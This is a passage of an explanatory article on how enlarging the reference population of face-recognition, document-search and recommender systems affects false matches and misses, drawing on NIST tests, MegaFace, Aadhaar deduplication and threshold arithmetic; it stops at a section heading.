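# How a growing reference population changes an AI system's errors

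## What a reference population is, and three ways it can grow

A reference population is the stored set of people, documents, items or users against which an AI system compares a new input, or from which it learns what is normal. Examples include the custody photographs that a police force searches, the papers behind a medical search tool, the articles and products that a website can recommend, and the past behaviour of that website's other visitors. These sets seldom stay the same size, because police forces add photographs, libraries add papers and shops add stock. Even if the model and its advertised test score stay the same, this growth can change what kinds of mistakes the system makes, how many it makes, and which people it makes them about.

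### How a system decides by comparison

Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel is nearly useless, because two pictures of the same person differ almost everywhere. So a neural network first turns each input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Engineers call it an embedding or, in face recognition, a template. Training adjusts the network until inputs that belong together get vectors that are close together.

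The system can then give any pair of vectors a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine ignores the vectors' lengths, while the dot product, a popular alternative, depends on them. Google's *Candidate generation overview* warns that the dot product can let popular items dominate a recommender, because items that appear often in training tend to get long vectors.

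The operator has to choose a rule for which candidates to report. The two basic rules are to report everyone who scores above a threshold, or to report the top few candidates whatever their scores. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist who runs US government tests of the technology, gives a toy list of eight candidates. The best scores 3.142, the next 2.998, and the last 0.016. An investigator who reviews the top eight sees all of them, while an automatic gate with a threshold of 3.0 reports only the best one. If the right person were the candidate at 2.998, the gate would miss them, but the investigator could still find them.

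*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), by the UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, describes how police use face search after an event. An officer submits a still image of an unknown person, called the probe. The set of enrolled images to search is the gallery (a small, chosen gallery is a watchlist). The algorithm turns the probe into a template, scores it against the templates in the gallery, and returns a list of candidates with the best match first. The operator sets the maximum length of the list and the threshold a candidate must pass to get onto it. Officers then judge whether any candidate is the right person. For its evaluation, the laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates in searches after an event, and up to six when an officer photographs someone with a mobile device and searches on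 the spot.

In a **document search**, the reference population is a corpus, the collection of documents that the system searches. The operator runs every document through the encoder in advance and stores the vectors. When someone types a question, the system encodes that too and ranks the documents by their similarity to it. The tool in *Leveraging Language Models and RAG for Efficient Knowledge Discovery in Clinical Environments* (2026) does this for research publications. It takes the top *K* by cosine similarity, where *K* is fixed beforehand, and pastes them in rank order after the question in a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer from them. This process is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Older search methods such as BM25, which *ReBOL* (2026) discusses alongside neural ones, score a document by the words it shares with the query. With either kind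 of method, a pure top-*K* rule always returns *K* documents, even when nothing in the corpus answers the question.

**A recommendation.** *From Sessions to Serving* (Hu, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes the recommender on the website of Autodesk, a maker of design software. One network encodes the visitor as a vector, using information such as what they clicked in this session, what they looked at on earlier days and which products they own. Another encodes each item in the catalogue (the set of things the site can recommend, such as customer stories, product pages and lessons) as a vector, using its title, description and type. The system selects the *K* items whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the visitor's and passes them to a separate ranking step, which determines what the visitor sees.

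Here the visitor corresponds to the probe and the catalogue to the gallery. Earlier visitors form another reference population, because both networks learned associations from records of their behavior. In an example from Google's course, if user A resembles user B, and B likes a certain video, the system can recommend that video to A, even if A has never watched anything like it.

Scoring every entry takes a lot of computation when there are millions of them, so Google points engineers to approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest vectors without checking them all. This adds another way to miss a match, because the search may never score the right entry, even if it is in the database and would score highly.

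### Names for the errors

Face recognition has the most careful vocabulary for this subject. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking a traveller's face against the photograph in their passport. Identification is a one-to-many search, in which the system searches a gallery of stored faces for a match. Only identification has a reference population that can grow in the sense relevant here.

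A search is mated if the person in the probe is in the gallery, and non-mated if they are not. This depends only on who is in the gallery, not on what the system returns, though people have long confused the two. Biometric Update, a trade publication, notes that "match" has often been used for what the international vocabulary calls "mated". Some tests use only mated searches and are called closed-set. Real use is mostly open-set, which *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) defines as searching for a person who may or may not be enrolled, without knowing beforehand which is true.

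Three rates follow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lays them out in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025):

- The **false match rate (FMR)** belongs to one-to-one comparison. It is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold.
- The **false positive identification rate (FPIR)** belongs to searches. It is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one match above the threshold. A search that returns five wrong people counts once, the same as a search that returns one.
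- The **false negative identification rate (FNIR)** is the share of mated searches that fail to return the right person.

Raising the threshold lowers FPIR but raises FNIR. Operators usually choose a threshold to meet a target FPIR, sometimes for security and sometimes just to limit how many candidates a reviewer must check. They cannot reuse one product's threshold in another, because some developers' scores run from 0 to 1 and others' from 300 to 10,000. NIST cautions that none of these scores is the probability that two pictures show the same person.

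FMR and FPIR are easy to confuse, and confusing them can make a search seem more accurate than it is. A search of a gallery with *N* people in it can go wrong in many more places than a single comparison can. If the person is not enrolled, the algorithm has to give low scores to all *N* entries, and if they are enrolled, to all but theirs. Even when the FMR is tiny, readers therefore need to know the gallery size to judge how often a search will go wrong. For most algorithms, a short formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* relates FMR to FPIR.

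A system that always returns its best 20 candidates, say, with no threshold will return 20 wrong people in every non-mated search, so its FPIR is always 100%. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, says that FPIR is not meaningful for systems of this kind. Whoever reads the list is responsible for avoiding a false identification.

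People who build document search and recommenders use different measures, because a query may have many right answers. Precision is the share of returned results that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant entries that the system returned. Suppose a corpus holds 20 papers that bear on a question, and the system returns ten, eight of which are relevant. Precision is 80% and recall is 40%. If the library then acquires 20 more relevant papers and the system returns the same ten, precision stays at 80% but recall falls to 20%. The reader gets the same list as before, so a drop in recall doesn't necessarily mean that the system found fewer relevant papers.

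Recall has a close counterpart in face search, the hit rate, which is one minus FNIR. None of the three rates above is a close counterpart to precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, because precision depends on FPIR, FNIR and the proportion of searches that are mated.

A system's *error profile* describes its mistakes more fully than any one of these numbers. It includes the rate and number of each kind of error, and how the errors are spread over groups of people. Two systems with the same average accuracy can have very different profiles. A single system's profile can also change greatly when its database grows, which is why it needs to be tested again.

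### Three kinds of growth

"The database got bigger" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement over growth comes from running them together.

**More wrong entries.** When someone is not in a police gallery, each face added to it is one more person the system could mistake them for. NIST describes this as "more chances" to make a false match. In document search, the equivalent is a distractor, a wrong entry that can be mistaken for the right one, such as last year's version of a policy or a paper on a different drug with a similar name. Even without a threshold, distractors can take up places in the top *K* and push the right document off the list.

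**A reference population can gain entries that could be the right answer.** A search for a person who is not enrolled cannot succeed, however good the algorithm. Enrolling that person makes the search "mated", meaning that there is a correct entry to find. Adding material on someone already enrolled can also help. The National Physical Laboratory cites guidance that operators should consider including several different images of the same person, where available, to make a match more likely. Similarly, a corpus can gain the one document that answers a question, or a catalogue can gain the item a customer wanted.

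**More people or queries can pass through the system** even if the stored population doesn't change. Suppose a watchlist has a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%. If 1,000 people who are not on it walk past the camera each day, about one of them sets off a false alert. If the operator installs cameras at a railway station and 100,000 such people walk past each day, about a hundred do. The algorithm, watchlist and rate haven't changed, but about a hundred people a day now have to explain who they are. For this reason, NIST treats search volume as a separate driver of false positives. The effect also applies to each group separately, so if operators search for members of one group more often, that group gets more false positives.

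These kinds of growth often happen together. Suppose a police force adds 100,000 custody photographs to its gallery. For almost any probe, all or nearly all of the new entries are wrong, but a later search for someone in those photographs may now find the right answer. Whether a new entry is wrong or right therefore depends on the query. If the force also gives more officers access because the gallery has become more useful, the number of searches rises too. In recommenders, the kinds of growth overlap even more, because a new user is both a query for suggestions and an addition to the population from which the system learns what to suggest to everyone else.

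### Size and composition

The size of a gallery can mean the number of images in it or the number of people. The police evaluation used a gallery of about 180,000 images. Nearly all of them were custody photographs, which came from only about 116,000 people because some had several custody records. ISO uses *N* in its formulas for the number of people enrolled, while the National Physical Laboratory uses it for the number of images. A statement that a gallery has doubled therefore needs to specify whether it refers to people or images.

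Reference populations also differ in composition, meaning how many members of each group they contain. The gallery that NIST uses to study demographic differences contains 94,115 women born in East Asia and 10,675 women born in West Africa, and NIST notes that unequal numbers are typical of galleries in use. Its researchers write composition as a vector, a list with one count per group. The counts add up to the gallery's total size, so two galleries of the same size can have very different compositions.

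Growth keeps the proportions of a reference population the same only if the newcomers have the same mix as the people already there, and there is rarely any reason to expect that. If a gallery of 500 men and 500 women gains 1,000 men, its size doubles and the share of men rises from half to three quarters. A custody database grows by adding people the police arrest, and a border database by adding people who travel. A corpus may gain thousands of documents in one language and a handful in another. Composition can also change without growth, when an operator replaces one watchlist with another of the same length. Drozdowski and colleagues use the term "watchlist imbalance effect" for differences in error between groups that result from the gallery's composition.

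### Three views of growth

One view is that a system makes more false matches as its reference population grows, because each added entry is another chance of error. Another is that engineers can keep error rates steady at any size with better models, adjusted thresholds and better search methods. A third is that a larger population contains right answers that a smaller one lacked, so a match found in it deserves more trust.

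## The view that every added entry is another chance of error

A search for someone who isn't in the gallery avoids a false match only if every entry scores below the threshold. NIST turns this into a formula for algorithms that carry out a search as *N* separate one-to-one comparisons, which is how most of them work. The chance that one wrong entry stays below the threshold is 1 − FMR. Now assume that the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the results of the others. Then the chance that all *N* entries stay below the threshold is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself *N* times, and the FPIR is whatever remains:

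FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

While *N* × FMR is much smaller than 1, this is very close to a simpler expression:

FPIR ≈ *N* × FMR

In that range, doubling the gallery doubles the rate of false alarms. The table below shows this effect for an FMR of one in a million, which *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues, 2025) gives as typical of current systems.

| People in the gallery | Average false matches per non-mated search | FPIR | FMR needed to hold FPIR at 1% |
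|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% | 1 in 1.2 billion |

A trial with 10,000 people would therefore look quite good, with one false alarm in a hundred non-mated searches. At a million people, most such searches give a false alarm, although the algorithm and threshold are the same. The simple approximation no longer holds at that size, because *N* × FMR equals 1 and the FPIR is only 63%. The product is still the average number of false matches per search, but about 37% of searches return none, 37% return one and 26% return two or more. To hold the FPIR at 1% with 12 million people, the operator needs an FMR of about 8.4 in ten billion, roughly 1,200 times stricter than one in a million.

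Some police searches cover far more than 12 million entries. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, cite the case of Robert Williams. Police wrongly arrested him after a search of about 49 million images for a match to a man filmed by a Detroit shop's camera. At an FMR of one in a million, a search of that size would produce about 49 false matches on average.

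The formula doesn't cover every product. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not make *N* separate comparisons, and that for some of these the FPIR does not rise with *N*. These algorithms are important evidence for the engineering view.

### The best wrong score rises

A non-mated search gives a false alarm exactly when the highest wrong score passes the threshold. That score is the maximum of *N* draws and tends to rise as *N* grows, which is another way to see why larger populations produce more false alarms. Similarly, the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village, even if the average heights are the same. Statisticians call the study of such maxima extreme-value theory.

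As a gallery grows, its highest-scoring wrong entry tends to score higher, even if the distribution of wrong scores stays the same. Suppose that distribution is a bell curve. Half the time, the best of 100 wrong entries will score more than about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. For 10,000 entries that figure is 3.8, and for a million it is 4.8.

The right person's score, by contrast, doesn't depend on who else is enrolled, because it comes from comparing two pictures of that person. If that score is always 4.5, the right person comes first in about 97% of searches against 10,000 wrong entries, but only about 3% of searches against a million. In practice the score varies with the photograph, so the decline is much more gradual.

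Measurements show the same pattern. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) plots algorithms' scores in galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people, and notes that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more similar people. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pangelinan and colleagues, who found that scores for wrong matches rose as more people were enrolled, while scores for correct matches changed little.

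Adding entries can also cause errors in mated searches, where the correct entry is present, because the highest score among the wrong entries can rise above the correct entry's score. The same can happen in document search as the corpus grows.

### Why one-to-one tests do not show the growth

Developers often test a system on a few thousand people and then sell it for use on millions. In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2022) examined whether two test results, the rank-one identification rate and the equal error rate, would change as the number of people grew. The rank-one identification rate is the share of searches for an enrolled person in which that person gets the top score. The equal error rate comes from one-to-one comparison, and is the error rate at the threshold where the share of different-person pairs accepted equals the share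 of same-person pairs rejected.

They began with artificial people, each described by ten random numbers that changed slightly between a first and a second "visit". With 1,000 people in the gallery, the right person came first about 58% of the time. With 64,000, that fell below 15%. The decline was almost linear in the logarithm of gallery size, so each doubling lowered the rate by about seven percentage points. They then repeated the test with custody photographs, using features from FaceNet, a face recognition network developed by Google, in galleries of 1,000 to 9,000 people. The decline was again almost perfectly linear in the logarithm of gallery size.

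The equal error rate stayed flat as the population grew, and the rest of the curve that plots false acceptances against false rejections didn't change either. For the artificial data, the curves for 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people lay on top of each other.

A one-to-one error rate is a fraction, so it stays about the same as the population grows. Adding people increases false matches and comparisons in the same proportion. If a probe falsely matches 100 faces out of 1,000, it should falsely match about 100,000 out of a million, and the rate is 10% both times. An investigator would notice the extra false matches immediately, but someone reading only the equal error rate would not, and a vendor can truthfully quote the same figure for a village and a country.

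Friedman and colleagues also write that there is no reason to expect the distribution of wrong scores to move as a gallery grows. This doesn't contradict Pangelinan's finding, because they mean the distribution of all wrong scores, whereas a search depends on the highest ones. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) shows that, for the same photographs, the distribution of wrong scores from searches is higher than the distribution from one-to-one comparisons.

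The seven points per doubling shouldn't be carried over to other systems. The system tested was deliberately weak, with only ten features, and the decline can't continue at that rate, since the line would reach zero at a few hundred thousand people. Friedman and colleagues also found that adding features could cancel the decline, and that the number required grew only with the logarithm of gallery size, which supports the engineers' view.

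### MegaFace and the million distractors

The best-known demonstration of the effect dates from 2015, when researchers mostly compared face recognition systems on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,000 photographs of 5,000 people. Several systems had scored above 99% on it, but in *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) suspected that the set was too small to show how well the systems would work in practice.

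"The MegaFace Benchmark: 1 Million Faces for Recognition at Scale" describes a test that used about a million Flickr photographs of more than 690,000 people as distractors. For each test person, one photograph was put in the gallery, and the person's other photographs were used to search for it. The searches were repeated with 10 distractors, 100, and so on up to a million, with the same test photographs each time.

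With 10 distractors, which the researchers considered equivalent to the older benchmark, the leading systems put the right person first more than 95% of the time. With a million, they did so 35% to 75% of the time, and two simple baseline methods fell below 10%. Systems that had looked almost the same on the small test differed widely on the large one. On photographs of celebrities, Google's FaceNet scored 70.5%, while systems from the companies NTechLab and 3DiVi scored 73.3% and 33.7%.

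In the million-face test, a difference in head angle between the two pictures of a person mattered little with 1,000 distractors but a great deal with a million. At that scale the systems were also worse at matching children than adults, and worse when the two pictures were taken many years apart. The extra errors therefore fell mostly on probes whose correct match was already weak, so that even a moderately good look-alike could score higher.

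Vareto, Costa and Schwartz (2016), in *Face Identification in Large Galleries*, saw a similar fall with an older kind of system that used hand-designed image features instead of a deep network. When they added up to 10,000 distractors to two sets of photographs, the rank-one rate fell on both. It fell further on the set with four pictures of each enrolled person than on the set with fifty. They attribute this difference to the number of pictures, but the two tests also used different image features, so the cause is uncertain.

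These accuracy levels are now out of date. By early 2020, the best algorithms, given good portraits, failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of 12 million people (NIST, 2020). Also, every search in MegaFace and in Vareto's study was for someone in the database, so they measured how often a look-alike outranks the right person, not how often a search for someone absent returns a stranger.

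### Comparing everyone with everyone

The number of chances for error grows much faster in deduplication, where an operator checks whether anyone in a database appears twice. The operator has to compare every person with every other, and *N* people form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten times as many people make about a hundred times as many pairs.

John Daugman, who devised the standard method of iris recognition, relates this to the birthday problem. In a group of only 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023), Daugman applies the same reasoning to false matches. The chance of at least one false match among all the pairs in a database of *N* entries is 1 − (1 − FMR)^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2), which passes one half when *N* reaches about √(1.386/FMR). The right-hand column below gives Daugman's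 results, and the middle column gives the corresponding gallery size for a single search.

| FMR | Gallery at which one non-mated search probably returns a false match | Population in which some pair probably matches falsely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 38 |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 | 1,177 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 693 million | 37,229 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 693 billion | 1.2 million |

Daugman applies the first row to faces, and suggests looking for the pair of doubles among the 38 people behind you at passport control. But an FMR of one in a thousand is very loose. At one in a million, which Durbet and colleagues consider typical, the figure is still only 1,177, about the size of a large school. For a billion people, they put the required FMR at about one in a billion billion. Daugman proposes using both irises, whose patterns vary so much more than faces that a small tightening of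 the threshold greatly lowers the FMR.

Even so, most operators don't need a standard as strict as "no false match anywhere". If staff can check the flagged pairs by hand, operators only need to keep the number of pairs manageable. In India's national identity programme, Aadhaar, people could gain a second set of subsidies by enrolling twice, so the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) compared each new applicant's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled. When 84 million people were in the database, UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* gave the FPIR as 0.057%. At a million enrolments a day, that left about 570 cases for manual review, according to Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal*.

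Dividing 0.057% by 84 million gives a false match rate of roughly one in 150 billion per comparison. If that rate had stayed the same until 1.2 billion people were enrolled, the FPIR would have risen to about 0.8%, or some 8,000 cases a day. The first 84 million enrolments would have produced about 24,000 false alarms in total, and all 1.2 billion would have produced about 4.9 million, which is 200 times as many false alarms from 14 times as many people.

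UIDAI could avoid this by tightening the threshold, but then it would miss more real duplicates. In a press release (UIDAI, 2012), it said that it missed 0.035% of duplicates and asserted that the system would scale to the entire population. In its report from that period, it said that the system's performance could not be accurately inferred from systems ten to a thousand times smaller. This is a good objection, but it also applies to UIDAI's own forecast, since the population was about 14 times as large as the database it had measured. India's state auditor, the CAG, later found cases of different residents receiving Aadhaar numbers with the same biometric data. UIDAI is still working on the problem. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document verification* described a new system that checks each enrolment against the database,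 using matching algorithms for fingerprints, faces and irises.

### Where the comparisons are not independent

All of these formulas assume that comparisons are independent and have the same chance of error. In practice, all *N* comparisons in a search use the same probe, so if blur makes the probe resemble one stranger, it probably makes it resemble others. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* reports that blur or low resolution in the probe can raise the FPIR significantly. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2010 attempt by Baveja and colleagues to predict identification rates from extreme-value theory. The predictions fitted real data poorly until the researchers sorted the images by quality.

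Clustering of this kind changes who gets the false matches. Suppose the average FMR is one in a million, but all the false matches come from the worst tenth of probes, which have an FMR of one in 100,000. In a gallery of a million, nearly every search with one of these probes returns false matches, usually about ten, and the other searches return none. The FPIR is 10%, while the formula gives 63%. In a gallery of 10,000, the FPIR is 0.95% and the formula gives 1%, so a trial at that size would hardly reveal that the errors were concentrated on a few people.

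So dependence can make the formula overestimate the FPIR, but it can't push the FPIR above *N* × FMR, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. That ceiling holds only if the FMR is right for the people in the gallery. Testers usually measure the FMR on pairs of unrelated people, but a national database contains brothers, cousins and twins. Daugman estimates that about 1% of people have an identical twin, and notes that current face recognition algorithms fail completely to tell identical twins apart. In a small gallery, an absent person's twin is probably absent too, but in a gallery that covers nearly the whole country, the twin is almost certainly present. About 1% of non-mated searches there would therefore return a false match at any usable threshold.

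In Aadhaar's case, the specified error rate per comparison does seem to have been too low. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, put that rate, about one in 870 billion, into the formula for 84 million people and got an FPIR of at most 0.97 in 10,000. UIDAI had measured about 5.8 in 10,000, six times as many. The calculated maximum holds even if comparisons are dependent, so dependence cannot explain the excess. Comparisons in the field must have gone wrong more often than specified, whether because of relatives, worn fingerprints, poor scans or something else.

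A small trial could not have revealed this directly. Moneylife's *How UIDAI goofed up pilot test results to press forward*, an article critical of the scheme, describes UIDAI's 2010 trial of two sets of 20,000 biometrics. Forty thousand records form at most 800 million pairs, about a thousandth of the number needed to expect one false match at the specified rate.

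## The view that engineering can hold errors steady

The formula FPIR ≈ *N* × FMR describes a system that nobody adjusts as its gallery grows, but developers and operators do adjust their systems, and many treat gallery size as one more thing to design for. If a gallery becomes ten times larger but each comparison becomes ten times less likely to give a false match, the FPIR stays the same. Operators can keep it steady by raising the threshold or searching fewer people, and developers can do so by rescaling the scores or building a better model. All four remedies work to some extent, but most have a drawback, usually more misses.

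### Raising the threshold

To set a threshold for a larger gallery, the operator divides the highest tolerable FPIR by the number of people enrolled. The result is the FMR the system needs. The operator then sets the threshold at the score that only this share of different-person comparisons exceeds.

A higher threshold also blocks some correct matches. Suppose again that wrong scores follow a bell curve, and that the scores of correct matches follow another of the same width. Measured in standard deviations above the average wrong score, correct matches average 8 for an ordinary model and 10 for a better one. The table shows what it takes to hold the FPIR at 1%.

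| People in the gallery | Threshold needed | Misses, ordinary model | Misses, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.75 | 0.06% | under 0.00001% |
| 1 million | 5.61 | 0.8% | 0.0006% |
| 12 million | 6.03 | 2.4% | 0.004% |

A gallery 1,200 times larger needs a threshold only about 27% higher, because a bell curve falls so steeply that a small rise excludes most of the remaining wrong scores. Even so, the ordinary model misses about 40 times as many people as before, while the better model's misses stay negligible.

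With real scores, a threshold high enough to limit false alarms also makes the system miss more people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured this effect for NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, using a gallery of 12 million people and 26.1 million custody photographs. With no threshold, the best algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.14% of searches for people in the gallery. When the threshold was set so that one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery gave a false alarm, the best algorithm missed 7.9% of those who were in it. The best algorithm in each case came from the Japanese company NEC.

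The second algorithm's misses stayed fairly flat until the threshold allowed only about one false alarm in 400 non-mated searches, or a false match in roughly one comparison in 10 billion, and then rose rapidly. Old or poor photographs gave some correct matches low scores, while twins and other look-alikes gave some wrong matches very high ones, so no threshold could separate the two. A few of the matches counted as false were actually correct, because the database listed the same person under two identities.

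The people missed because of a higher threshold are therefore mostly those whose stored photographs are out of date. In a gallery of 3.1 million, with the same limit of one false alarm in 1,000, an algorithm from Microsoft missed 2.7% of people photographed within the previous two years and 25.9% of those photographed more than 14 years earlier. With no threshold, the figures were 0.3% and 1.6%. A database that has grown for 18 years also contains photographs that old, unless the operator replaces them.

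### Keeping the wrong scores in place

With some algorithms, the operator does not need to recalculate the threshold as *N* grows. NIST found that these algorithms stabilise the upper tail of the wrong scores, which keeps the FPIR constant. More commonly, the FPIR rises in proportion to *N*. NIST cites an NEC algorithm as an example of a constant FPIR and one from the Chinese company SenseTime as an example of a rising one.

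NIST tests algorithms as sealed software, so it can measure the steady tail but cannot see how a developer produces it. One simple method would be to correct scores for gallery size. In the bell-curve example, software could subtract the typical best wrong score, about 2.5 in a gallery of 100 and 4.8 in one of a million, from every score in a search. The best wrong score would then be close to zero in both galleries, and one threshold would give roughly the same FPIR in each.

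The subtraction also lowers the right person's score. A score of 6 would become 3.5 in the smaller gallery and 1.2 in the larger. Subtracting a number that depends only on gallery size is the same as raising the threshold by that number, and it causes the same misses. A buyer who is shown a flat FPIR therefore also needs to see the FNIR at the same gallery sizes.

Normalisation can work better than a higher threshold for every search if it uses the other scores from the same search. If blur has raised a probe's scores against many strangers, the software can raise the threshold for that probe alone, without making sharp probes harder to match. But testers can't calculate such an algorithm's FPIR from its FMR, so they have to run full searches to measure it.

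### Better models

A better model has the strongest record of the four remedies. It widens the gap between the scores of correct and wrong matches, which leaves more room to raise the threshold.

Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. With a 2014 NEC algorithm, 0.2% of comparisons between different people would score at least as high as this pair. With algorithms from 2024 and 2025, by Idemia and Paravision, fewer than one in two million would. In a gallery of 12 million, the older algorithm would rank about 24,000 strangers at least as high as Lennon, and the newer ones would rank fewer than six that high.

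NIST saw the same improvement when it repeated an old test exactly. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) report in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that the best algorithm of 2013 failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches of a database of 1.6 million people. The best algorithm of June 2018 failed in 0.23%. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm in 1,000 searches for people not in the database, misses fell from 9.7% to 1.6%. The researchers credit deep convolutional neural networks, which had almost entirely replaced older methods.

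The 2018 and 2019 reports also show how misses grew with the gallery. In 2018, the most accurate algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.27% of searches of 640,000 people and 0.45% of searches of 12 million. In the 2019 report, a newer algorithm missed in 0.26% and 0.31% of these searches. A gallery almost 19 times larger raised the newer algorithm's miss rate by only about a fifth.

Grother and colleagues fitted this growth with a power law, *aN^b*, where *a* and *b* are constants for each algorithm. For some of the more accurate algorithms in 2019, *b* was about 0.06, so doubling the gallery raises misses by about 4%. For the best algorithm in the 2018 report, *b* was 0.17, or about 12% more misses per doubling. Misses grew slowly because most of the higher wrong scores produced by adding people are still lower than the scores of correct matches. The 2018 report calls this "benign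 growth" the fundamental reason face recognition is useful in large searches.

These are strong results, but they come from searches with no threshold, for people who were in the gallery. A search for anyone else would still have returned a list of strangers. The 2018 report does include miss rates at a fixed FPIR of one in 1,000, and they seem much worse: 1.6% at best with 1.6 million people, and 10.7% with 12 million. But the smaller gallery came from an older set of photographs, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of size.

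More recent results are better. NIST's public leaderboard ranks search algorithms by their FNIR at an FPIR of 0.003, according to a 2025 talk by the face recognition company ROC. The best FNIR on the gallery of 12 million was 0.12% in February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. It was 0.07% by April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. If an algorithm makes a separate comparison with each of the 12 million entries, an FPIR of 0.003 requires an FMR of one in 4 billion. With good photographs, a modern system can therefore search 12 million people and make few errors of either kind.

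Part of the improvement since 2019 came from changes to the test images. NIST (2021) removed unsuitable ones, such as tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts, which lowered every algorithm's miss rate. NIST paused its face tests in August 2025, partly to bring in new datasets (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, 2025). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had placed first in the custody-photograph searches, but results after the pause may not be comparable with the 0.07%.

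The chosen FPIR of 0.003 also makes the technology look a little better than a stricter rate would. It means one false alarm in 333 non-mated searches, and in the 2019 report misses began to climb steeply at rates just below that. An operator who runs a million non-mated searches a day would get 3,000 false alarms, and would probably want a stricter threshold. In a June 2026 talk, Grother still showed high scores for wrong matches mixed in with those for correct ones in searches of 12 million people. He attributed them to twins, siblings and mislabelled identities, the last of which a better model cannot fix.

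Better models also help only the operators who install them. Face recognition software usually doesn't change until the customer upgrades it, and Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a separate risk. A police force can therefore let its gallery grow for years while relying on accuracy figures for newer software it hasn't installed.

### Searching fewer people

An operator who knows roughly whom to expect can avoid searching a large gallery. In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which a camera at the departure gate compares each passenger with a gallery of the people booked on that flight. To hold the FPIR at one in 3,333, a system that compares the probe with every entry needs an FMR of about one in 1.4 million for a flight of 420 people, compared with one in 40 billion for a gallery of 12 million.

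Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated this kind of boarding. They built 567 galleries of 420 travellers each from photographs taken on arrival in the United States, and searched them with photographs taken on departure. They then repeated the test with galleries of 42,000, about the number a central airport checkpoint might need. At both sizes they set the threshold for an FPIR of one in 3,333, so the test shows what a hundredfold increase costs in misses when the operator holds false alarms steady. These are some of the results with one stored photograph per person:

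| Algorithm | Submitted to NIST | Misses, 420 people | Misses, 42,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-010 | February 2021 | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| Idemia-008 | March 2021 | 0.15% | 0.49% |
| CloudWalk-HR-000 | February 2021 | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| Neurotechnology-008 | March 2021 | 0.59% | 4.12% |
| Neurotechnology-007 | October 2019 | 2.02% | 31.93% |
| Idemia-004 | June 2018 | 8.13% | 17.81% |

Miss rates were often about three times as high in the larger galleries as in the smaller ones, but the best algorithms stayed below 1%. Grother and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as modest and found that the choice of algorithm mattered more than gallery size, which supports the engineering view. But a buyer could not have told from a test on the smaller galleries which algorithm to choose for the larger ones. VisionLabs had the lowest miss rate with 420 people but came third with 42,000,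 behind CloudWalk and Idemia. Neurotechnology's older algorithm looked usable at a departure gate, but at a central checkpoint, which has a larger gallery, it would have failed to recognise almost a third of travellers.

Even a small rise in the miss rate can mean many more missed people. At 0.13%, a system checking flights of 420 passengers misses on average about one passenger every two flights. At 0.61%, a checkpoint with 42,000 travellers misses about 256 of them, compared with about 55 if the rate had stayed at 0.13%.

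Storing more photographs of each person also reduced misses. VisionLabs' miss rate in the 420-person galleries fell from 0.13% to 0.02% when the galleries held an average of six earlier photographs per traveller.

A small gallery can leave out people who should be in it. The government may have no earlier photograph of a first-time visitor, or the airline's passenger list may contain a mistake. The camera then cannot recognise someone who has every right to board, however good the algorithm is, and airline staff have to check their identity another way. The method also depends on having a passenger list or similar list. Police trying to identify a stranger from a shop's camera don't have one, and if they narrow the search by guessing the person's age or home town, a wrong guess excludes that person from the search.

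Software can also narrow a search automatically. Grother and colleagues found in 2019 that the search time of several algorithms grew much more slowly than the gallery, so these algorithms were presumably not scoring every entry. The fastest, from Dermalog, searched 12 million photographs in 0.85 milliseconds on a single processor core, but it was much less accurate than a slower algorithm from the same company.

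### When the photographs are poor

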